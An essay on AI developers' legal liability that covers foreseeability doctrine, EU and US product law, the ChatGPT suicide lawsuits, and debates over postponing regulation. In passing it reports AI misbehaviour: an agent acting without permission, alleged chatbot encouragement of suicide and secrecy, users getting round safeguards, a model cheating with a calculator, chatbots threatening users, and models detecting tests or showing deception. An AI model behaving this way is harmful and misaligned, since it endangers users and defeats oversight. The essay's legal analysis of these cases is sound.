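The argument is weaker about opacity than about autonomy. No decision tree can hold a conversation or plan a week of hospital operations, so for many tasks the realistic alternative to an opaque system is no system. Building one is still a choice, but so is driving, and drivers are liable only if they drive carelessly. Abungu himself writes that the risks of abstraction are "inseparable from the benefits". That is a good reason not to make plaintiffs trace an injury to one design decision, but it undercuts the suggestion that developers could easily have chosen otherwise.

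Developers have much more choice about what an opaque system can do. Even if nobody can explain why an agent tries to turn on a stove, its developer can still keep it from turning the stove on without permission. A hospital can require a nurse to approve any change that moves a heart patient down the list. These precautions make the systems somewhat slower and less convenient, but they don't require progress in interpreting neural networks.

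Abungu also notes that courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to a defendant whose conduct left the plaintiff without evidence. In one of his examples, a 1948 California case, two hunters fired at the same time and the victim couldn't tell which had hit him. The court made each hunter prove that he hadn't caused the injury, but both had already been careless. The case is a good precedent for helping a plaintiff who has shown that a developer was careless but can't trace exactly how the harm occurred. It has little bearing on whether the developer owed a duty or was careless in the first place.

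His categories also risk making every injury foreseeable. It is hard to think of an injury by an AI agent that doesn't involve misuse, misalignment or malfunction, so the test would exclude almost nothing. Abungu accepts this, because breach and proximate cause would still limit liability. His proposal therefore amounts to a rule that developers of autonomous agents always owe people reasonable care not to injure them physically. This rule is sensible and close to what the American Law Institute recommends for everyone, but it doesn't need a theory of abstraction to support it.

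Abungu's proposal also leaves the developer's best argument available, because it would not change the law on proximate cause. A defendant could still tell the jury at that stage that the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. Weil's proposal targets that stage, so the two would work better together. Even alone, Abungu's would make a practical difference, because a plaintiff whose case survives can usually demand the company's internal documents, and the company has more reason to settle. Careful developers would also face more trials that they should eventually win, a drawback he plays down.

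### The Learned Hand formula

Once a court finds a duty, it has to decide how much care was enough. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Juries rarely do this calculation, but it captures much of what they are supposed to consider.

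Suppose a confirmation button for the stove would cost $5 per home per year and prevent every such fire, and the average fire does $500,000 of damage, including injuries. If the chance of a fire is 1 in 50,000 per home each year, the expected loss is $10, so leaving out the button is careless. If the chance is 1 in 200,000, the expected loss is $2.50, and the developer can reasonably leave it out. The break-even point is 1 in 100,000.

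Now suppose nobody knows the probability. Some engineers think it is 1 in 10,000 and others 1 in a million, so the expected loss is between 50 cents and $50. The developer can still weigh these possibilities, even if it claims that the calculation is impossible and that it therefore did nothing wrong. If there is only a 10 percent chance that the pessimists are right, the average probability is about 1 in 92,000 and the expected loss is $5.45. The button is worth having even though it will probably never be needed.

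The developer could also find out more about the risk. To rule out a rate above one serious fire per 100,000 years of home use with 95 percent confidence, it would need about 300,000 years of use without one, which is impractical before a launch. Counting how often the agent turns on a stove without being asked is much easier. If one in 500 of those incidents would start a serious fire, the developer needs to show only that they happen less than once per 200 years of home use. A one-year test in 600 homes with no such incidents would be enough.

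If courts treated an unknown probability as zero, they would reward companies for not testing. American law partly prevents that, because defendants are responsible for what they should have known, and courts expect manufacturers to test their products and have an expert's knowledge of them. Ramakrishnan thinks liability can still discourage AI developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find. An internal memo estimating the chance of a fire, for example, would be very useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. He concludes that lawsuits aren't enough and that, before anyone gets hurt, government bodies or neutral experts should check whether developers are investigating risks properly.

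### Product liability in the United States

A plaintiff can also sue over the product itself. Product liability can be strict, meaning the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts apply strict liability most fully to manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its intended design, such as a cracked bottle. Most complaints about AI are different, because every copy of the software is the same and the plaintiff objects to its design or the lack of a warning.

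Rane explains that courts have two main tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether the maker failed to use a reasonable alternative design. Abungu's agent would probably fail both, since people don't expect their stoves to turn themselves on at night, and a version with a confirmation button would have been safer at little cost. Under the first test, the plaintiff wouldn't have to explain why the agent turned on the stove.

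Foreseeability often still matters in design cases, though. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. This test is close to asking whether the maker was careless, so courts that follow it largely apply a negligence standard under the name of strict liability.

Makers must also consider foreseeable misuse, and as in negligence, whether a misuse counts as foreseeable can depend on how specifically it is described. Owen mentions a woman who shut herself in the boot of a car to kill herself, changed her mind and was stuck for nine days because there was no release latch inside. A court held in 1984 that this was unforeseeable. That is certainly true if the question was whether someone would attempt suicide this way, but less clear if it was whether someone might get trapped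 in a boot. One court held that fertilizer makers couldn't have foreseen the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, while another held that an aircraft maker might have foreseen that an insecure cockpit door would help hijackers kill people on the ground, as in the 2001 attack. AI developers often publish lists of prohibited uses, which makes it hard for them to claim that nobody had thought of those uses.

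It is still unsettled whether AI software counts as a product. Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly resolved the question for software in general. Even if AI software is a product, product liability may not cover a model that its developer gives away or uses only internally, or one that is stolen.

Some scholars would go further and make AI developers strictly liable for all harm their systems cause, as the law does for blasting with explosives. Courts would then no longer need to estimate the probability of a fire, since the developer would pay for each one. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer would bear the full cost of the harm while much of the benefit goes to other people, so it might withhold useful abilities. This objection is serious for a model that helps thousands of hospitals find security flaws, but less convincing for a stove agent, whose buyers receive most of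 the benefit and can pay for it in the price.

### The European Union

American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive includes software, and therefore AI systems, in its definition. The directive took effect in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to apply to older ones.

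Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. This is close to Abungu's conclusion, but the directive doesn't rely on Abungu's theory.

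The directive also has a rule similar to Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. Courts must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. The European Commission proposed separate rules to help people who sue over AI on the basis of fault, but withdrew them in 2025.

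Unpredictability can still be a defence. Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance or on what its competitors usually do.

A 2001 English case about the old directive shows how narrow the defence can be. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known that some donated blood carried the virus, but for years they had no test to tell which bags did. The High Court rejected the defence because the general risk was known. English decisions don't bind EU courts, but the same reasoning would apply to many AI failures, since developers know that agents sometimes take actions nobody asked for, even if they can't predict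 which action will be next. The defence would be more likely to succeed where the type of failure was one that no researcher had described or could have found by testing.

The defence also weakens over time. The relevant period includes the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, and a company that runs an agent from its own servers and updates it monthly keeps a great deal of control. If researchers discover a danger a year after launch, the company can't rely on what people knew at launch.

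Member states can offer more protection. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the development risk defence completely, Spain excluded it for food and medicines, and France excluded it for products derived from the human body. The new directive lets states keep such measures if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new ones, but only for specific categories of products, and only if the measures are proportionate and serve the public interest. A government could therefore try to remove the defence for AI agents that control household appliances, for example, but would have a harder time removing it for all software.

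The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they cause harm. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to assess and address the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, by up to 16 months for systems used in areas such as hiring and education.

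The Act requires a provider to assess risks in writing before any accident, when nobody yet knows which description of a risk would help in court. The Act's definition leaves the level of detail open, so the provider still has to decide whether to write "users may rely on the system too much" or something more specific. A company that ignores the assessment requirement may also find it harder to defend itself later, because the new liability directive requires courts to presume a defect if a product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

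## The unforeseeability defence in lawsuits and statutes since 2025

American courts are hearing dozens of lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides and killings, and OpenAI has argued in several of them that it couldn't have foreseen what its users would do. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on that argument after hearing evidence. State legislators have started to change which defences AI companies can use.

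### The Raine family's allegations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, written by the law firm Edelson PC, they allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, offered to help with a farewell note and discouraged him from letting his family find out. They claim negligence and strict product liability, and call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" rather than an "unforeseen edge case".

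Most of their evidence that OpenAI could foresee the danger comes from OpenAI itself:

- In May 2024 the company's published rules for its models said that ChatGPT should let users with mental health problems feel heard and should not "change or quit the conversation". A revision in February 2025 warned that a model might cause harm just by following instructions, and gave self-harm as an example.
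- OpenAI's monitoring software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence.
- A safety report of August 2025 gave GPT-4o, the model he had used, a perfect score on self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions. Its score in longer conversations was 73.5 percent.
- On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a blog post saying that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

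The safety report and the blog post appeared four months after Adam died, so they show what OpenAI knew in August rather than in April. OpenAI wrote in the post that it learned about the problem "over time", and the complaint does not specify whether that happened during testing or afterwards. The February rules are better evidence of what OpenAI knew before his death, but they are much less specific.

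The family also overstates how much the rules changed when they say that ChatGPT previously had to refuse any discussion of suicide. The old rule, as they quote it, covered only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and the 2025 version still told the model not to encourage or enable it. Listening to a suicidal person is also standard advice. Their stronger allegation is that OpenAI told ChatGPT to stay in these conversations even though its safeguards weakened as the conversations went on.

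The Raines also make an unpredictability claim, arguing that OpenAI should have warned them because ordinary parents and teenagers "could not have foreseen" the danger. This is consistent with OpenAI being able to foresee it, because the company had test results and conversation logs that no parent had seen.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer to the complaint on 25 November 2025. In the filing's most criticized sentence, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said that "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the death, Adam contributed to it through his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that the company said he had broken its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and getting around its safeguards.

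Lawyers routinely file lists like this because, under California procedure, a defendant who leaves a defence out of the answer may lose the right to use it later. They include every defence that might apply, even ones that contradict each other. The words "to the extent that" let OpenAI blame Adam without admitting that ChatGPT caused anything. The list therefore doesn't show that "unforeseeable use" is the company's main argument or its considered opinion about chatbots.

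OpenAI seems to rely more on causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that a full reading of the conversations shows ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death. It also said that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family had quoted selectively from the conversations, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

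These facts may help OpenAI dispute causation, but they weaken its claim that the use was unforeseeable, because a chatbot that tells someone 100 times to seek help is responding to a danger its developer had prepared it to recognize.

### What OpenAI would have to prove

In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if the defendant proves that the misuse was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable and was therefore the sole cause of the harm. Ordinary carelessness by the user only reduces the damages. If a jury valued a family's loss at $10 million and put 20 percent of the blame on the user, the company would owe $8 million.

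OpenAI's own rules make the complete defence difficult. A company that bans using its product for self-harm has obviously thought of that use, and one that requires parental permission must expect some teenagers not to ask for it. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, complained that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". That goes too far if Adam deliberately got around the safeguards, but people have been getting around chatbots' safeguards for years, so OpenAI could have expected it.

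How foreseeable the harm seems will also depend on how specifically it is described. OpenAI could describe a teenager who broke several rules and ignored repeated advice to get help, which sounds unusual. The family describes a vulnerable young person who turned to a friendly chatbot during a crisis, which sounds almost inevitable with hundreds of millions of users. A more useful description is of a risk that a user keeps talking about suicide for weeks while the safeguards become less reliable. That description suggests precautions, such as testing long conversations before release or having a person review an account after repeated warnings.

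The Raines may lose even if they prove that the danger was foreseeable. In 1988 the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man who had come to them for help, because foreseeing the danger was not enough to create a duty. The Raines can reply that those counsellors were accused of doing too little, while OpenAI allegedly designed a product that made things worse. They would still have to persuade a jury that Adam would probably have lived if the product had been safer, which may be the hardest part of their case.

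### Where the case stands

In a February order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raine case, so that one judge would manage the stages they have in common. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused the cases until that judge took over.

By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). On 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI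 Over Teen's Suicide*). No trial date has become public, and in November the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

Any ruling on foreseeability matters more because the cases are coordinated. Schulman could end many of them at once by deciding that OpenAI owed its users no duty to guard against suicide. If he decides that it did, the plaintiffs can share the cost of searching the company's internal tests and emails for evidence of what it knew.

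The facts differ from case to case, however. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) mentions the parents of Zane Shamblin, who sued in November 2025 over their son's death. He was 23, so OpenAI can't argue that he needed parental permission. A later death may also be easier to call foreseeable, because the company had already seen the earlier lawsuits.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

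The best-known ruling so far came in a Florida case that Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of talking to a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (May 2025) reported that the federal judge, Anne Conway, had refused to dismiss the case.

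The companies had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. This would be a stronger defence than unforeseeability, because it could protect them even from claims over harm they expected. Conway wasn't ready to accept it. According to Futurism, she wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She did dismiss a claim that they had intentionally caused emotional distress.

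She also allowed the product liability claims to continue. A George Mason University paper on chatbot liability (2026) lists this as the first important point of the ruling. She treated the app as a product insofar as the alleged defects lay in its design rather than in the ideas its characters expressed. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) expects product liability to be a main framework for the next wave of AI lawsuits, with foreseeable misuse as one of the disputed questions.

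Under Florida law, a duty of care arises when someone's conduct creates a general and foreseeable risk to others. By letting the negligence claim continue, Conway accepted that Garcia had alleged such a risk. But a judge has to assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the risk was foreseeable. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and several similar ones in January 2026, on undisclosed terms, before any jury had decided what they should have foreseen.

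### When the victim is someone else

Foreseeability becomes harder to prove when a user harms another person. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. In September 2026, the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied in October that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

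OpenAI is right that it can't predict individual crimes from user numbers alone. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one in ten million of them was planning a shooting, that would be 70 people, and the company could be confident that they existed without knowing who they were. The case should therefore depend on what this user wrote, whether OpenAI's software flagged it, and what a reasonable company would have done.

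Another plaintiff avoids much of this difficulty by alleging that OpenAI had reason to worry about one particular ChatGPT user, her stalker. In a suit described by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), she argues that OpenAI owed a duty to her "and other foreseeable victims" when it decided whether to provide, restore or continue access for people it knew or should have known were dangerous. The wording is designed to satisfy Cardozo's requirement in *Palsgraf* that the defendant be able to foresee harm to the person suing. If OpenAI had been warned about this man, she has a stronger argument than a plaintiff who can point only to the general risks of chatbots.

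In another case over a killing, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a mentally ill man who killed his 83-year-old mother, claims that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled on a procedural question in the case, rejecting OpenAI's argument that the lawsuit was too similar to one already in state court, according to Courthouse News.

### California bars the autonomy defence

California has barred a different defence, the claim that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, added by Assembly Bill 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, applies this bar to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. It expressly allows any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability and evidence that someone else was partly to blame.

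Suppose an AI agent turns on a stove at night and starts a fire. The developer could make some arguments but not others:

| The developer's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| "The agent decided to do this on its own, so we didn't cause the fire." | No |
| "Nobody could have anticipated that an agent would use a stove to heat a room." | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| "Faulty wiring started the fire, not the stove." | Yes, as evidence about causation |
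| "The installer switched off the safety confirmation." | Yes, as evidence of someone else's fault |

Supporters of the law argued that people who build and profit from AI shouldn't be able to blame the machine. Opponents called the law premature, with some justification, since courts showed little sign of accepting the defence. In the best-known attempt, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave about fares. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. Still, a law that blocks only a bad argument does little harm to honest defendants, and it is easier to pass before companies come to rely on that argument.

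The law will probably matter most when several companies are involved. For example, if a hospital uses an agent that one firm built and another adapted, the three can no longer all blame the software, but they can still blame one another. A plaintiff may therefore need to sue all three.

The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. A plaintiff suing for negligence still has to prove carelessness, and a developer can still recast the first argument in the table as the second. Judges will have to distinguish testimony that no test had ever shown similar behaviour, which is evidence about foreseeability, from testimony that the agent "made its own decision", which is the barred defence in different words. AB 316 would also do little to help the Raines, because OpenAI, in its answer, blames the user rather than the chatbot.

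### Illinois and the largest disasters

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026 by Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits even when the harm was foreseeable. According to Fortune (2026), it would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply even if AI had helped someone create or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

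OpenAI supports an Illinois bill that would shield AI companies from lawsuits. A company would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or hadn't published safety and transparency reports, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. PPC Land describes OpenAI's support as a shift from mostly resisting restrictive bills to backing one that critics consider unusually permissive. The bill was still in the Illinois Senate in April.

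Anthropic opposes the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's relations with state and local governments, told Fortune that transparency legislation shouldn't give developers a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He exaggerated, because reckless companies would still be liable, but the bill would remove liability for ordinary carelessness, which is what most negligence cases are about.

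A company is careless if it should have recognized a danger, but usually reckless only if it knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway. A developer that never tested whether its model could help design a virus could therefore be better protected than one that found its model could do so and released it with inadequate safeguards. The reporting requirement would remove this advantage only if it forced companies to test for that danger and publish the results.

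The threshold also creates a strange incentive, because a developer can owe less when more people are hurt. If a careless release seriously injures 99 people who would each receive $1 million in damages, the developer owes $99 million, but it may owe nothing if one more person is seriously injured.

The best argument for limiting liability is that a single disaster could bankrupt a company that was only slightly careless, and fear of this could keep useful models off the market. The United States has limited the liability of nuclear power companies since 1957 for a similar reason, but it also requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool that compensates victims. Supporters of the Illinois bill would have a stronger case if they proposed similar requirements for AI companies.

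OpenAI's positions on Raine and on the Illinois bill are consistent, since Raine concerns a single user and the bill concerns mass casualties. But because OpenAI supported a bill that names mass-casualty disasters, it will be hard for the company to claim later that nobody could have imagined them.

### When warnings become evidence

A plaintiff can usually use a company's own statements against it in court, and AI companies publish many about what might go wrong. A safety report is the most useful document if it describes a specific failure, gives its rate and predates the injury. A list of prohibited uses helps less, because it also supports the defence that the user broke the rules.

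Warnings to investors are usually weaker evidence, because lawyers write them to cover as many risks as possible. Microsoft, which is also a defendant in the coordinated California cases, has told investors since 2018 that AI algorithms "may be flawed". That warning would fit almost any harm and suggests no precaution. A filing is more useful to a plaintiff if it describes a particular behaviour the company has already observed.

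Describing a known problem as only a possibility can also create legal risk. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company for warning that security problems might happen when it allegedly already knew of a flaw that exposed users' data. An AI company that knows its agents have ignored instructions could face the same complaint if it tells investors only that they might do so.

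Anthropic's statements to investors and legislators differ in emphasis. Its October 2026 prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, whereas in June Amodei had asked legislators for compulsory tests of whether companies could lose control of their models. A prospectus has to cover many other subjects, from competition to taxes, so the difference in length is weak evidence of inconsistency. But after telling both audiences that the danger is real, Anthropic could hardly argue in court that nobody had foreseen a model escaping its developer's control. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, or that the particular failure was of a new kind.

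If candid reports can be used as evidence against them, companies may publish less. Keeping a report private doesn't solve their problem, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents, and a hidden warning looks worse to a jury than a published one. A company that stays silent can also face claims that it failed to warn its customers. The greater temptation, which Ramakrishnan warned about, is not to investigate at all.

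The lawsuits have not stopped OpenAI from publishing awkward findings, such as the calculator hacking its researchers described in 2026. But admitting that a model cheated with a calculator is much less risky than admitting that it encouraged suicide. Nobody outside the company knows which tests it decided not to run or publish.

American law already protects some kinds of candour. Courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that a company made its product safer after an accident, though California allows such evidence in strict liability cases. Federal law also keeps the official report on a plane crash out of lawsuits for damages, while letting the victims' families use the underlying facts. Legislators could give AI safety reports similar protection. A family could still obtain the test results and question the engineers, but couldn't use the company's published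 analysis as an admission of fault. This would encourage openness and disadvantage victims much less than the Illinois bill would.

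## Uncertainty as a reason to postpone regulation

Opponents of California's ban on the autonomy defence called it premature, and legislators hear the same objection to many AI bills. The full argument for waiting has four premises:

1. Nobody knows yet what effects AI will have.
2. Rules written in ignorance do harm.
3. Waiting will bring the missing knowledge.
4. Waiting costs little in the meantime.

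The argument depends on all four. If legislators learn nothing by waiting, for example, they will be no better placed to act in five years.

The first premise is only partly true. Nobody can say how AI will affect friendship by 2035, but before releasing a chatbot, developers can often identify the kinds of harm it may cause and estimate their frequency.

### The case for waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several calls to delay AI regulation and then argues against them. In one, Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". Marginal risk is the danger that AI adds to what computers already make possible. If anyone can find the recipe for a poison with a search engine, a chatbot that repeats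 it adds little danger, and a law against such chatbots would protect hardly anyone. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and negligence also still apply to AI while governments wait.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who are academics, make a better case for postponing regulation than Casado, whose firm invests in AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI's effects to spread over decades because hospitals, companies and government offices change slowly. If so, legislators have time to react. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use that time to gather evidence. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as limiting who may build powerful models, could concentrate power in a few companies.

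The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 shows how badly a technology rule can age. When Congress passed it, computer storage was expensive and people usually downloaded their email. Congress assumed that anyone who left a message on a company's server for more than 180 days had more or less abandoned it, and let the police obtain such messages without a warrant. Then free webmail arrived, and people kept their old messages on company servers. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the police needed a warrant anyway. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to correct the law, but the Senate never passed the bill, so Congress failed to fix even an obvious mistake. The law did protect newer messages, though, so it may have been better than no law.

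AI rules based on computing power could become outdated in a similar way. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power when it answers. That extra power doesn't count towards the threshold, so a model below the threshold may become more dangerous than one above it. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, a sensible precaution that Congress didn't take in 1986.

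California is probably the best example in favor of waiting. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and said that the state's approach had to rest on evidence and science. He asked a group of experts for advice, they reported in June 2025, and that September he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The state used the delay to get expert advice and then passed a law, though supporters of SB 1047 can complain that they lost a year and several of the bill's provisions.

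In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years, regardless of what researchers found in that time. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### Whether waiting brings knowledge

Waiting has brought some knowledge about AI. Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, said in February 2026 that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Some leading models had since shown new abilities, including early signs of deception and cheating.

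Bengio and colleagues say legislators face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report recommends no policy, but it gives several reasons to doubt that the evidence will emerge without intervention. Developers have an incentive to withhold important information, and testing before release has become harder because models more often recognize that they are being tested.

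Evidence about AI also goes out of date. The report, which covers research published before December 2025, says that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the end of 2026, the best agents often finished tasks that would take a person a day or more. If legislators wait for a thorough study of today's models, those models may no longer be in use when it is finished.

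Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is biased towards what is easy to measure and what companies choose to share. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, which other developers could have learned from.

They also warn against treating a good record as proof of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. If one flight in ten ended in disaster, a shuttle would still have a 39 percent chance of completing nine in a row. A few uneventful years with AI would be similarly weak evidence against a rare disaster, though good evidence against a common one.

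### The Collingridge dilemma

Knowledge about a technology's effects can also come too late to be of much use. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) called this the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, control has become "costly and slow".

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Now everyone knows about the problems, but whole cities depend on cars. Some of the resistance to change is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it.

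The dilemma undermines the fourth premise, because the period in which change is easy passes while governments wait. But it doesn't show that governments should regulate early, since early rules are the most likely to be wrong. Collingridge advised making decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, think that researchers who cite the dilemma have neglected his other suggestions, such as keeping several technologies available and preferring many small units to a few huge ones.

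Some AI decisions are much easier to correct than others. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user in a day, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. A school can decide not to renew a one-year software subscription, but it may not be able to rehire teachers it has dismissed. Legislators who don't know whether a product is dangerous can still ask how hard it would be to withdraw.

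Croy found a gap in Collingridge's reasoning. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes might be. But Collingridge had said such predictions were impossible early on. If people knew nothing, Croy argues, they might as well choose at random.

Croy answers that predictability is a matter of degree. The consequences of electric cars were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of petrol cars in 1908, because by then people had 80 years' experience of cars. Chatbots are also less new than they look. Legislators already knew something about social media, telephone helplines and bad medical advice before teenagers began confiding in chatbots.

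### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that ignorance can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is also a reason to require labels, because labels help people learn what they are eating.

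They propose 15 policies that would produce evidence whatever the main risks turn out to be. For example, developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess risks and have outsiders do the same, report serious incidents, and document how they would shut a system down. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 policies as of February 2025, and Britain and the United States had fully adopted one each.

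Compulsory reports would also reduce companies' temptation to avoid investigating risks, since the law would specify what they must report. A company could still submit harmless generalities, so the policy depends on officials who can tell a serious risk assessment from a perfunctory one.

Casper and colleagues underestimate the burden of regulation. They call the downside of requiring registration above a computing threshold "practically negligible", because at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. That is fair for registration, but an outside assessment needs scarce experts and could delay a release by months. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this, but that doesn't address the burden on other developers.

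The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues criticize a 2024 article by 17 researchers that called for "science- and evidence-based AI policy", and complain that it didn't disclose five authors' company ties. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties don't make the article wrong. The article also called for a registry and incident reporting, without saying what regulators should do about them. Narayanan and Kapoor want more evidence too. In practice, the two sides mostly disagree over whether governments should ask companies for information or make them provide it.

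### The tobacco companies' call for more research

Critics of postponing regulation often cite the tobacco industry. On 15 December 1953, the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The executives worked with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they announced in 448 newspapers.

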